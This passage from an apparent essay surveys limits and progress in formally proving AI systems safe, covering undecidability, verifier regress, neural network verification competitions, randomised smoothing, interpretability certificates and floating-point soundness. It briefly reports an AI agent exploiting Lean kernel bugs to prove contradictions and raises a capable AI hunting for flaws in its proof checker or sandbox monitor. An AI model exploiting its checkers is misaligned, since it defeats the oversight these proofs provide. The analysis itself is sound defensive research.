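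The proof is correct, but it assumes that a suitable judge exists. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining this judge is the main practical difficulty, and that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it. The filter also needs the judge to always halt and a default output that is acceptable for every input. Refusing to answer may be harmless for a chatbot but not for a system flying an aircraft.

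Halting on every input isn't enough for decidability, either. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and outputs "bad" if T has halted by then and "good" otherwise. It halts on every input, but it always outputs "good" exactly when T never halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program always outputs "good". Checking every input works for Melo and colleagues' networks because they always halt and their inputs have a fixed length.

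Loops cause further problems. A language model keeps writing until it produces an end-of-text token, which it might never do, so developers cap the number of tokens. An *agent* puts the model inside another loop, in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues note that this outer loop can break the guarantee unless it has its own cap. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many, such as a hundred small bank transfers that together empty an account.

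### Who verifies the verifier?

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) makes another argument, which would apply even to a program with a finished proof. He argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checked it, and that each checker needs checking in turn. Since this never ends, "we are never given a 100% guarantee of correctness", only a rising probability. He extends the conclusion to AI on the grounds that an AI can serve as a verifier and verifiers are unverifiable.

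Neither the tic-tac-toe program nor any mathematical proof can be verified with absolute certainty. He notes that his own argument is "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". The regress would be a special problem for AI only if each verifier were as hard to check as the thing it verified.

Small proof checkers avoid the need for an endless series of ever more powerful verifiers. People don't have to trust the program that found the proof, however large that program is. Yampolskiy mentions a computer proof that takes up 200 terabytes, which no person could read. The checker for a proof like that can still be a short program, and people can inspect it, write a second one independently, or prove it correct using another system. Each of these reduces the chance of an error.

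In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that AI supervisors face a version of the regress, because a supervisor able to verify everything a general AI does must itself be a general AI and so needs a supervisor too. This may be a serious problem for plans in which one AI judges another by watching it. But a proof checker doesn't have to understand or anticipate the system, because whoever wants to run the system has to supply the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this keeps checking fast, but says it also prevents the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

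Kang and Kim list four things that people must still trust once a checker has accepted a proof of safety:

- **The checker is sound.** They report that Lean's developers recently fixed several bugs in its kernel that could have let it accept false proofs. AI systems helped to find them, and an OpenAI agent turned one bug into two different ways of proving a contradiction.
- **The axioms are consistent.** From contradictory axioms, a checker would accept a proof of anything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so this trust has to come from elsewhere.
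- **The definitions capture what people mean by "safe".**
- **The model matches the system that people actually run.**

The Lean bugs show that the risk is real, and it grows if a capable AI writes the proof and looks for flaws in the checker. A second, independently written checker helps because a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both. A possible inconsistency in standard mathematics is a much smaller worry. Errors in the definitions or the model are the most likely to matter for AI, and checking the checker would not reveal them.

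### Unpredictable actions

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents a proof by contradiction that people can't predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. That inference is doubtful. Someone could run a copy of a deterministic system on the same inputs and see every decision in advance without becoming more intelligent. At most, the proof shows that people can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions by their own reasoning.

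Even that wouldn't rule out a proof of safety, as the lift example showed. Yampolskiy's own examples include Deep Blue and AlphaZero, game-playing programs whose developers didn't know which moves they would make. If such a program picks each move from a list that its programmers have proved contains only legal moves, it will never make an illegal one, no matter how much better it plays than they do.

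Yampolskiy quotes researchers who make much the same point, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who write that people may be able to inspect a smarter agent's design and predict the consequences of running it. He accepts that people can make some predictions about the AIs they design, but still concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow from his proof.

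Unpredictability matters more when the specification is about consequences. Proving that a chess program makes only legal moves is easy because the rules define legality exactly. Nobody has a list of harmless actions, and an action that looks harmless may be one step in a plan that no person would have thought of. A superintelligence could be proved to follow every rule in its specification and still cause harm that the rules didn't cover.

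*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. But undecidable behaviour doesn't by itself make safety unprovable. Some questions about the interpreter with no network instruction are undecidable, for example, but one can still prove that it never sends data.

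### Where the difficulty comes back

The theorems show that nobody can build a checker that correctly decides whether any given program is safe. More computing power or a cleverer AI wouldn't change this. Kang and Kim prove that the limit remains even when a learned model suggests where to look for violations, however good its suggestions are. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses related theorems to argue that an accurate and trusted AI must fall short of human reasoning.

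The limit becomes a practical problem when a system can rewrite itself without restriction. A proof that the current program is safe may not cover the rewritten one, and Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always decide whether the next change will preserve safety. His proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the change". He accepts that people can verify a single fixed system, and that the result doesn't apply if designers allow only a suitably limited set of changes.

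Another option is to let a system change itself only when it can prove that the change is safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no universal certifier of self-improvements can exist, but it also discusses a similar design, the *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

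This runs into the *Löbian obstacle*, named after the logician Martin Löb. His theorem implies that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A system that must prove its successor's reasoning trustworthy may therefore be unable to approve a successor that uses the same axioms. People who already trust those axioms can avoid part of the problem by keeping a fixed checker outside the system and requiring a proof about each new version's behaviour.

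Useful proofs may also be too hard to find. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with statistical evidence that a change improves performance on a stated objective, and limits the total risk of error across all the changes. The paper describes this as a weaker guarantee, and a change that improves performance doesn't necessarily improve safety.

Arbitrary code brings the difficulty back in much the same way. CSER's suggestion that an AI needn't run arbitrary subroutines is hard to follow for agents whose job is to write and run programs. Developers can run that code in a *sandbox*, an enclosure that blocks forbidden operations. Kang and Kim point out that developers then don't need a proof about each program, but do need to show that every way out of the sandbox passes through the monitor. That claim is about one piece of software that people designed,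 so it is a much better candidate for a proof.

Undecidability isn't the main obstacle to proving that a trained network is safe if the network doesn't change. If its inputs and outputs also have a maximum length, it always halts and there are finitely many cases to check, though far too many to check one by one.

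## What has been proved about real neural networks?

Even a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different forms, so verifiers for neural networks reason about whole regions of inputs at once. The user chooses a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is not in U,

where f is the function the network computes. The claim is false only if there is a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output is in U. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

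### A proof for a tiny network

Neural networks alternate weighted sums with simple non-linear steps. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. Testing can't settle this, since there are infinitely many pairs of inputs.

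*Bound propagation* computes the range of possible values at each step of the network in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound on y is correct but too weak to prove the specification. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although they can't both output 1, because one is positive only when x₁ is larger and the other only when x₂ is larger.

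*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all inputs, so y never exceeds 1. If the specification had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the proof would have failed, and the verifier could have found the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

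Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Many modern verifiers bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines keep track of how each neuron depends on them, which the plain ranges did not.

Replacing neurons with straight lines can give loose bounds. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), again with inputs between 0 and 1. The first neuron is *stable*, since x₁ + x₂ is never negative and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second is *unstable*, because x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. Replacing the unstable neuron with its line gives an upper bound of 2.5, but the output never exceeds 2. Splitting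 on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the exact maximum, because the output is 2x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and neither can exceed 2.

### Why the work can grow exponentially

Each unstable neuron that a verifier splits on can double the number of cases. Twenty neurons can give about a million cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. With good bounds, a verifier can usually settle most branches early, but no known method is fast on every network.

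In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, and a fast method for solving any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, so there is probably no verifier that is fast on every ReLU network.

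The proof translates an NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of one such neuron per clause is 0 exactly when every clause holds. A few more neurons rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the sum ever reaches 0 could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

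NP-completeness is a much milder obstacle than undecidability. For a given ReLU network and a specification made of simple inequalities, branch and bound always finishes eventually. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, and a trained network needn't resemble a 3-SAT formula, so researchers have to find out by experiment how hard real networks are to verify.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran all the verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, running out of time earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers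 then rescaled the points so that every family of problems counted equally.

The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 families. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The network therefore lacked the property in more than a third of the solved problems.

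These networks are learned, so if Yampolskiy's safety claim is about learning rather than randomness, the 1,982 proofs are evidence against its most general form. How strong that evidence is depends on the networks' size and what the specifications require.

The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 families.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
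|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

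The total of 3,164 depends heavily on the smallest networks. Nearly a third of the problems come from the sentence classifiers, which have only 128 hidden neurons. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, from which the classifier decides, for instance, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The specification requires the classifier to give the same label to every point in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something anyone could type.

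The 45 collision-avoidance networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on when to turn. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advice. Under one specification, the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues' original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

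VGG16 is more than 10,000 times larger, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerns one photograph and holds if small changes to certain pixels can't change the label. Some properties allow changes to only one pixel, others to all 150,528 colour values. A proof about one pixel covers a tiny part of what a 138-million-parameter network can do, so a network's size is a poor measure of how much anyone has proved about it.

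A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved. They use *attention*, which multiplies and rescales quantities that all depend on the input, and this is harder for verifiers to bound than ReLU. The designers had also removed the images that a simple method could verify and most of those with a known counterexample. The success rate on this family is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary image.

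### Verifiers that give wrong answers

Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made this verifier in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, which wrote most of the program. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no wrong answers.

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers, or counterexamples that the organisers couldn't confirm. Agate had 955 of these errors, and its developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and the winner one. NeuralSAT still came fourth overall, because 86 of its errors were in one family and the rescaling never takes a family's score below zero.

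The organisers can catch only some errors. They usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, they run the network on the proposed counterexample. A tool that wrongly claims a proof gets full points if nobody finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but the designers had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a false proof was unlikely to be caught.

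SobolBox can give a correct answer without proving it. It samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says these reports are not sound. It still earned full points for 115 supposed proofs about the collision-avoidance networks because the properties did hold. On a network with a rare, dangerous failure, it could miss the failure and wrongly report that the property holds.

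Two families address this problem. One consists of 3-SAT formulas turned into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers know every answer. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on this family. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard to find. NeuralSAT made eight errors on it.

A better remedy would be for each tool to output a proof that a small checker can confirm. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs will matter even more as AI writes more of the verifiers.

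### Accuracy with a proof

Most of the competition's image problems concern *local robustness*, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular image changes the label the network gives it. Researchers became interested in this property because of *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the network gives them a wrong label.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by up to 2 at the same time. A network's *standard accuracy* is the share of test images it labels correctly. Its *certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters the label.

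Ladner and colleagues report these figures for networks trained with *certified training*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images. Certified training also uses bound propagation to estimate the worst error within the radius around each image, and adjusts the weights to reduce that too. This makes the networks more robust and easier to verify.

| Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
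|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

At the smaller radius, the gap between the two accuracies is 17.5 percentage points. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images, and timeouts account for at most 6.58 points. The remaining 10.92 points are about 1,100 images that the network labels correctly but for which the verifier found a small change that makes the label wrong. At the larger radius, such failures account for more than 20 of the 21.7 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from faults in the networks, which even a perfect verifier would not remove.

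A wider version of the first network shows the verifier's limits. Its standard accuracy is higher, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.28%, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. If the network is robust on all of those images, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, while the narrower network's is at most 72.62%. The wider network might therefore be more robust, but nobody has been able to show it.

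### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's weights at all. It begins with any classifier f, such as an ordinary trained network. To label an image x, it adds random noise to every colour value, records f's label for the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier F gives the label that comes up most often:

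F(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each value. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label has a probability p above one half, F keeps that label for every change to the image of size less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

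This is because moving the image slightly also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The share of copies with a given label can therefore change only by a limited amount, whatever f is. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". After a change of size 0.1, at least 81% still do. The label is guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of size 0.32 could move one colour value by about a third of its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5/255 each.

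*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) states the theorem for any base classifier, deterministic or random. The classifier can be any size because the proof uses only its outputs. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies the same formula to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have a different structure from ordinary neural networks.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so people estimate it from a sample. If all of 200 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 98.5% with 95% confidence, and the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.54. Proving a larger radius takes more copies. The guarantee is statistical, but like Rabin's bound for the primality test, it doesn't depend on which inputs people choose, as long as the program draws new random samples each time.

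*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates based on 200 samples with the results of actual attacks on a system that uses a language model to recognise malicious network traffic. In every test, the attacks did less damage than the certificates allowed, and on one dataset the measured robustness was up to 30 points higher than the certified accuracy. Part of that gap exists because certified accuracy also counts as failures the inputs that the system got wrong before any attack.

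Smoothing is therefore another case where randomness makes a guarantee possible. The original network may be deterministic and too large for any verifier, but adding noise turns it into a system with a provable property. The drawback is that the network has to recognise noisy images. With more noise, the same p gives a larger certified radius, but the noisy copies become harder to classify, so p tends to fall.

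### From a stable label to a safe system

A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, since no change to an image alters its output. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the network also labels correctly, but this requires images that people have already labelled, so it doesn't cover new photographs.

*Global robustness* covers every pair of nearby inputs, so it doesn't depend on which images are chosen. It can't require the same label for every pair, because any network that distinguishes cats from dogs must change its answer somewhere. Athavale and colleagues therefore require the same label only when the network's confidence is high for both inputs. Earlier verifiers for this confidence-based property could handle only 15 ReLU neurons. The new tool handled networks with up to 500, including one that classifies particles at CERN, and the researchers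 checked the central parts of its soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. Ordinary image networks are still far larger.

Small changes to pixel values also don't include most of the ways real images vary, such as fog, a new camera angle or a sticker on a road sign. One family of competition problems uses slanted handwritten digits instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The winner proved 64 of the 72 properties in this family and refuted the other 8. But a second neural network generates the slanted digits, so the proofs cover only the images that this network can produce.

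A correct and stable label is only one step towards a safe action, because a car that reliably recognises a stop sign might still brake too late. The collision-avoidance properties come closer to safety because they concern the advice itself, over whole ranges of positions and speeds, but a quarter of them turned out to be false.

Another family, cersyve, comes closer still. It contains 12 small networks, each of which combines a controller, the equations of the system it controls and a learned *safety certificate*, a function that marks some states as safe. The specification requires that every state marked as safe satisfies the safety constraint, and that the controller always takes the system from a marked state to a marked state. This is an invariant, like the random walker's position staying between 0 and 10, so it covers the system's behaviour however long it runs. The winner proved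 the specification for six of the networks and refuted it for the other six.

Those six proofs show that a system with learned parts can be proved safe if "safe" is defined precisely and the equations describe the real system. But the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six numbers describe the state of each system they deal with. Nobody knows how to write that definition or those equations for a general-purpose AI, and faster verifiers alone won't provide them.

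### How far the proofs reach into language models

Text models are harder to verify because their input is a sequence of separate tokens, which has no natural range of values to bound, and because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that only observes a model's outputs may have to try every sequence. They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, which computer scientists already know how to analyse.

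A *weighted automaton* has finitely many states, and each token it reads moves it between them with certain weights. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives a number for the whole text, such as its probability. Agarwal and colleagues start with a transformer with a single attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens so far, and they show that a program can do this one token at a time by keeping running totals. They then approximate the program with an automaton, using a table of the program's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length.

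The first step takes the newest token as given, since it determines the weights in the average. The program has to start again for each new token, so it isn't yet a machine that reads a text once. The second step quickly becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, allowing beginnings and endings of just two tokens gives a table with more than 10²⁰ entries. A statistical test can check whether an automaton matches a model closely enough, but an automaton that matches closely on average can still miss a rare and dangerous answer. So far these results are theoretical, and nobody has used them to verify a working chatbot.

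*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The model has many *attention heads*, each of which assigns weights to the tokens it draws information from. The researchers tried to prove that the token with the largest weight stays the same when every number representing the input text changes by up to 0.001. They succeeded in 70.2% of cases in the first layer. Attacks had shown that no method could exceed 72.7% there, so this result is close to the best possible. In the second layer they succeeded in 47.9% of cases, against a ceiling of 78.1%.

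They also tested whether the model's choice of next token stays the same under changes of up to 0.002. This held for 45 of 50 prompts when they considered only the 20 most probable tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they considered the whole vocabulary.

These results aren't full proofs beyond the first layer. The researchers estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, rather than use the strict bound, which is much looser. They attacked 450 certified and borderline cases and found no counterexample, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the factor is large enough.

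The changes are also extremely small, between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region contains no text except the original prompt. Such a certificate can't show that the model would respond the same way to a reworded request. Certifying larger models is also slow. One second-layer certificate for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters took about 45 minutes.

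The certificates do give information about how the model works. Earlier researchers had identified two first-layer heads that both detect repeated names and seemed to do the same job on unaltered text. Under changes of 0.0005, one kept its top token in 100% of the certified tests and the other in 1.7%.

*Interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a network, might offer a way around the specification problem. If researchers could identify the internal features that represent deception or making a weapon, they might be able to specify that those features never become active, instead of listing every harmful output. Since a large model's internal activity is hard to read directly, researchers often train a second, simpler network to reproduce part of it using features that people can label.

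*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines how reliable those labels are. In its opening example, an auditor would block a request about cultivating a pathogen because its features suggest disease, but would allow a slightly reworded version because its features suggest workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff looked for such changes in five families of open models by replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst cases they found, an average of only about 11 of GPT-2's 20 most active features stayed in the top 20 with one type of replacement network, and about 18 with another. When a language model reworded the whole sentence, the average for the first type fell to about 5.

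Part of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-synonym replacements, so an accurate description of its internal activity should sometimes change too. To separate this from the replacement network's errors, Ladner and Althoff used a neural network verifier to bound the difference between the model's activity and the replacement network's copy of it, across a whole region around each sentence. The bounds were large, especially in later layers. Attacks also found large actual differences there, so the verifier's looseness doesn't explain the large bounds.

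Training the replacement network to take these bounds into account reduced the proven maximum error by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place, probably because the model's own activity shifts so much. A specification written in terms of such features would therefore depend on labels that can change when a word is replaced with a synonym.

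The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff propose linking the proofs by showing that every possible output of one layer lies inside the region that the next layer's proof covers. They have not yet managed this for GPT-2, where the regions they can currently handle at layer 6 are about five times too small.

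## Does a proof still hold when the system runs in the world?

A verifier proves something about a mathematical description of a network, but the network people use is a program running on a chip in a car, a phone or a data centre. If the description is wrong about the arithmetic, the hardware or the surroundings, even a correct proof can't be relied on for that network.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a total. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can therefore be wrong about a running network even when the verifier's mathematics is right. In one of their examples, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 in the usual 64-bit number format if a computer works from left to right, and to 1 if it does the subtraction first.

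Suppose a specification requires this sum to be greater than ½. A verifier that calculates exactly gets 1 and reports that the specification holds, but a network that adds from left to right violates it. Giving the verifier more digits doesn't help, because that only brings its result closer to exact arithmetic, which the deployed network doesn't use.

Szász and colleagues therefore restate the problem for the network as it runs. Instead of a single output f(x), they consider r(x), the set of all outputs that the running network has a non-zero probability of giving for the input x. With X again the inputs and U the unsafe outputs, the verifier has to prove that

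for every x in X and every z in r(x), z is not in U.

The set r(x) has only one member on a deterministic machine but can have many on a machine that may add numbers in different orders. The specification must hold for every member, however improbable. Dijkstra's rule for non-deterministic programs likewise requires every permitted choice to lead to an acceptable result.

Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, and a single neuron may add thousands, so checking every order is infeasible. Bound propagation uses just one order, and Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting range can leave out totals that other orders produce. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably give the lowest total. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest and highest totals is NP-hard.

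To test existing verifiers, researchers made networks that recognise handwritten digits but behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a GPU, labelled 98.11% correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% one at a time. The table shows which of eight published verifiers detected the bad behaviour.

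| Verifiers | Depends on precision | Depends on order (easy to detect) | Depends on order (harder) | Depends on order (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |

β-CROWN is a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Szász and colleagues put the four successes on the harder test down to luck, because nothing in those verifiers' methods guarantees them.

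The failures in the last column are less alarming than they look. That network behaved normally in all eight computing set-ups the researchers tried, so only an unusual order of additions would trigger its failure. The precision failure is easier to trigger, but developers can avoid it by verifying a network at the precision it will run at.

These networks were also sabotaged on purpose. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at ordinary networks as well. Murray started with a certifier that other researchers had formally verified, and which does its own calculations exactly. It compares two numbers. The *margin* is how far the score of the network's chosen label exceeds the score of a rival label. The *Lipschitz constant* L is a limit on how much the margin can change for each unit of change in the input. For changes of size up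 to ε, the label is stable if

margin > L × ε.

For example, if the margin is 5, L is 10 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 3, so the label stays the same. But this guarantee holds only in exact arithmetic.

Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary networks tested, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the sizes people normally use, a search of the test images found none. When an attacker had altered the weights, at least 24 of 9,549 certificates for a digit classifier were false at the normal size, as were at least 370 (7.9%) for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have exposed them.

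### Closing the arithmetic gap

One remedy is to fix the order of additions and give that order to the verifier. Szász and colleagues prove that simple bound propagation is then sound for the running network, provided it also uses the same precision and rounding rules. The repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang could therefore help with verification as well as with replaying failures. Determinism is an advantage here, as Yampolskiy's distinction would suggest, but it isn't enough by itself, because a verifier that doesn't account for the order can be just as wrong about a deterministic machine.

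Another is *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores each number as a whole number of small units, as a shop counts in pence. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total fits in memory. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit.

A verifier can also allow for every order at once by using a wider bound. However a computer adds n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

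(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 numbers of size 1, this comes to about 0.06. The true error is usually much smaller, so a verifier that uses the bound will reject some networks that are in fact fine.

Murray's own certifier uses error bounds of this general type. It calculates a limit D on how far rounding could move the result for any input in the permitted range, and the test becomes, roughly, margin > L × ε + D. The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image. The stricter test reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, but extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of it.

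So far the method covers only simple, fully connected networks. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has proved correct. Even so, rounding looks like a problem engineers can solve, though doing so would reduce speed or the number of networks they can certify.

### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Whether a particular chip works as designed is a question about the world, and Fetzer argued that no deduction can settle it. A proof that a program adds correctly doesn't show that a computer with ageing transistors will add correctly tomorrow.

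No proof can guarantee what a physical object will do, but a conditional proof is still useful. It shows that the program meets its specification if the hardware behaves as described, so engineers can concentrate on checking the hardware.

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows what such conditions look like. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which programs may use which parts of the memory, so one bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as its specification requires. The proof assumed that several other things were correct:

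- the compiler, which translates the C code into instructions for the processor
- about 600 lines of code that programmers had written directly in the processor's own language
- the code that starts the machine up
- the hardware

Later work extended the proof to the compiled instructions on some processors, so those versions don't require trust in the compiler. The proof still assumes that the hardware works correctly, so a verified kernel can fail if its memory changes without being written to. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells. Attackers have used this to extract secret keys.

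A flipped bit can break a deterministic program as easily as a non-deterministic one. So if the gap between a proof and the running system means that nobody can show a non-deterministic system to be safe, the same is true of deterministic systems.

Proofs of this kind have nevertheless held up well in practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, in which expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into real vehicles protected by verified software. The verified parts, including seL4, withstood the attacks, even on a manned helicopter. These tests are evidence that the proofs' assumptions were good enough, at least against those attackers.

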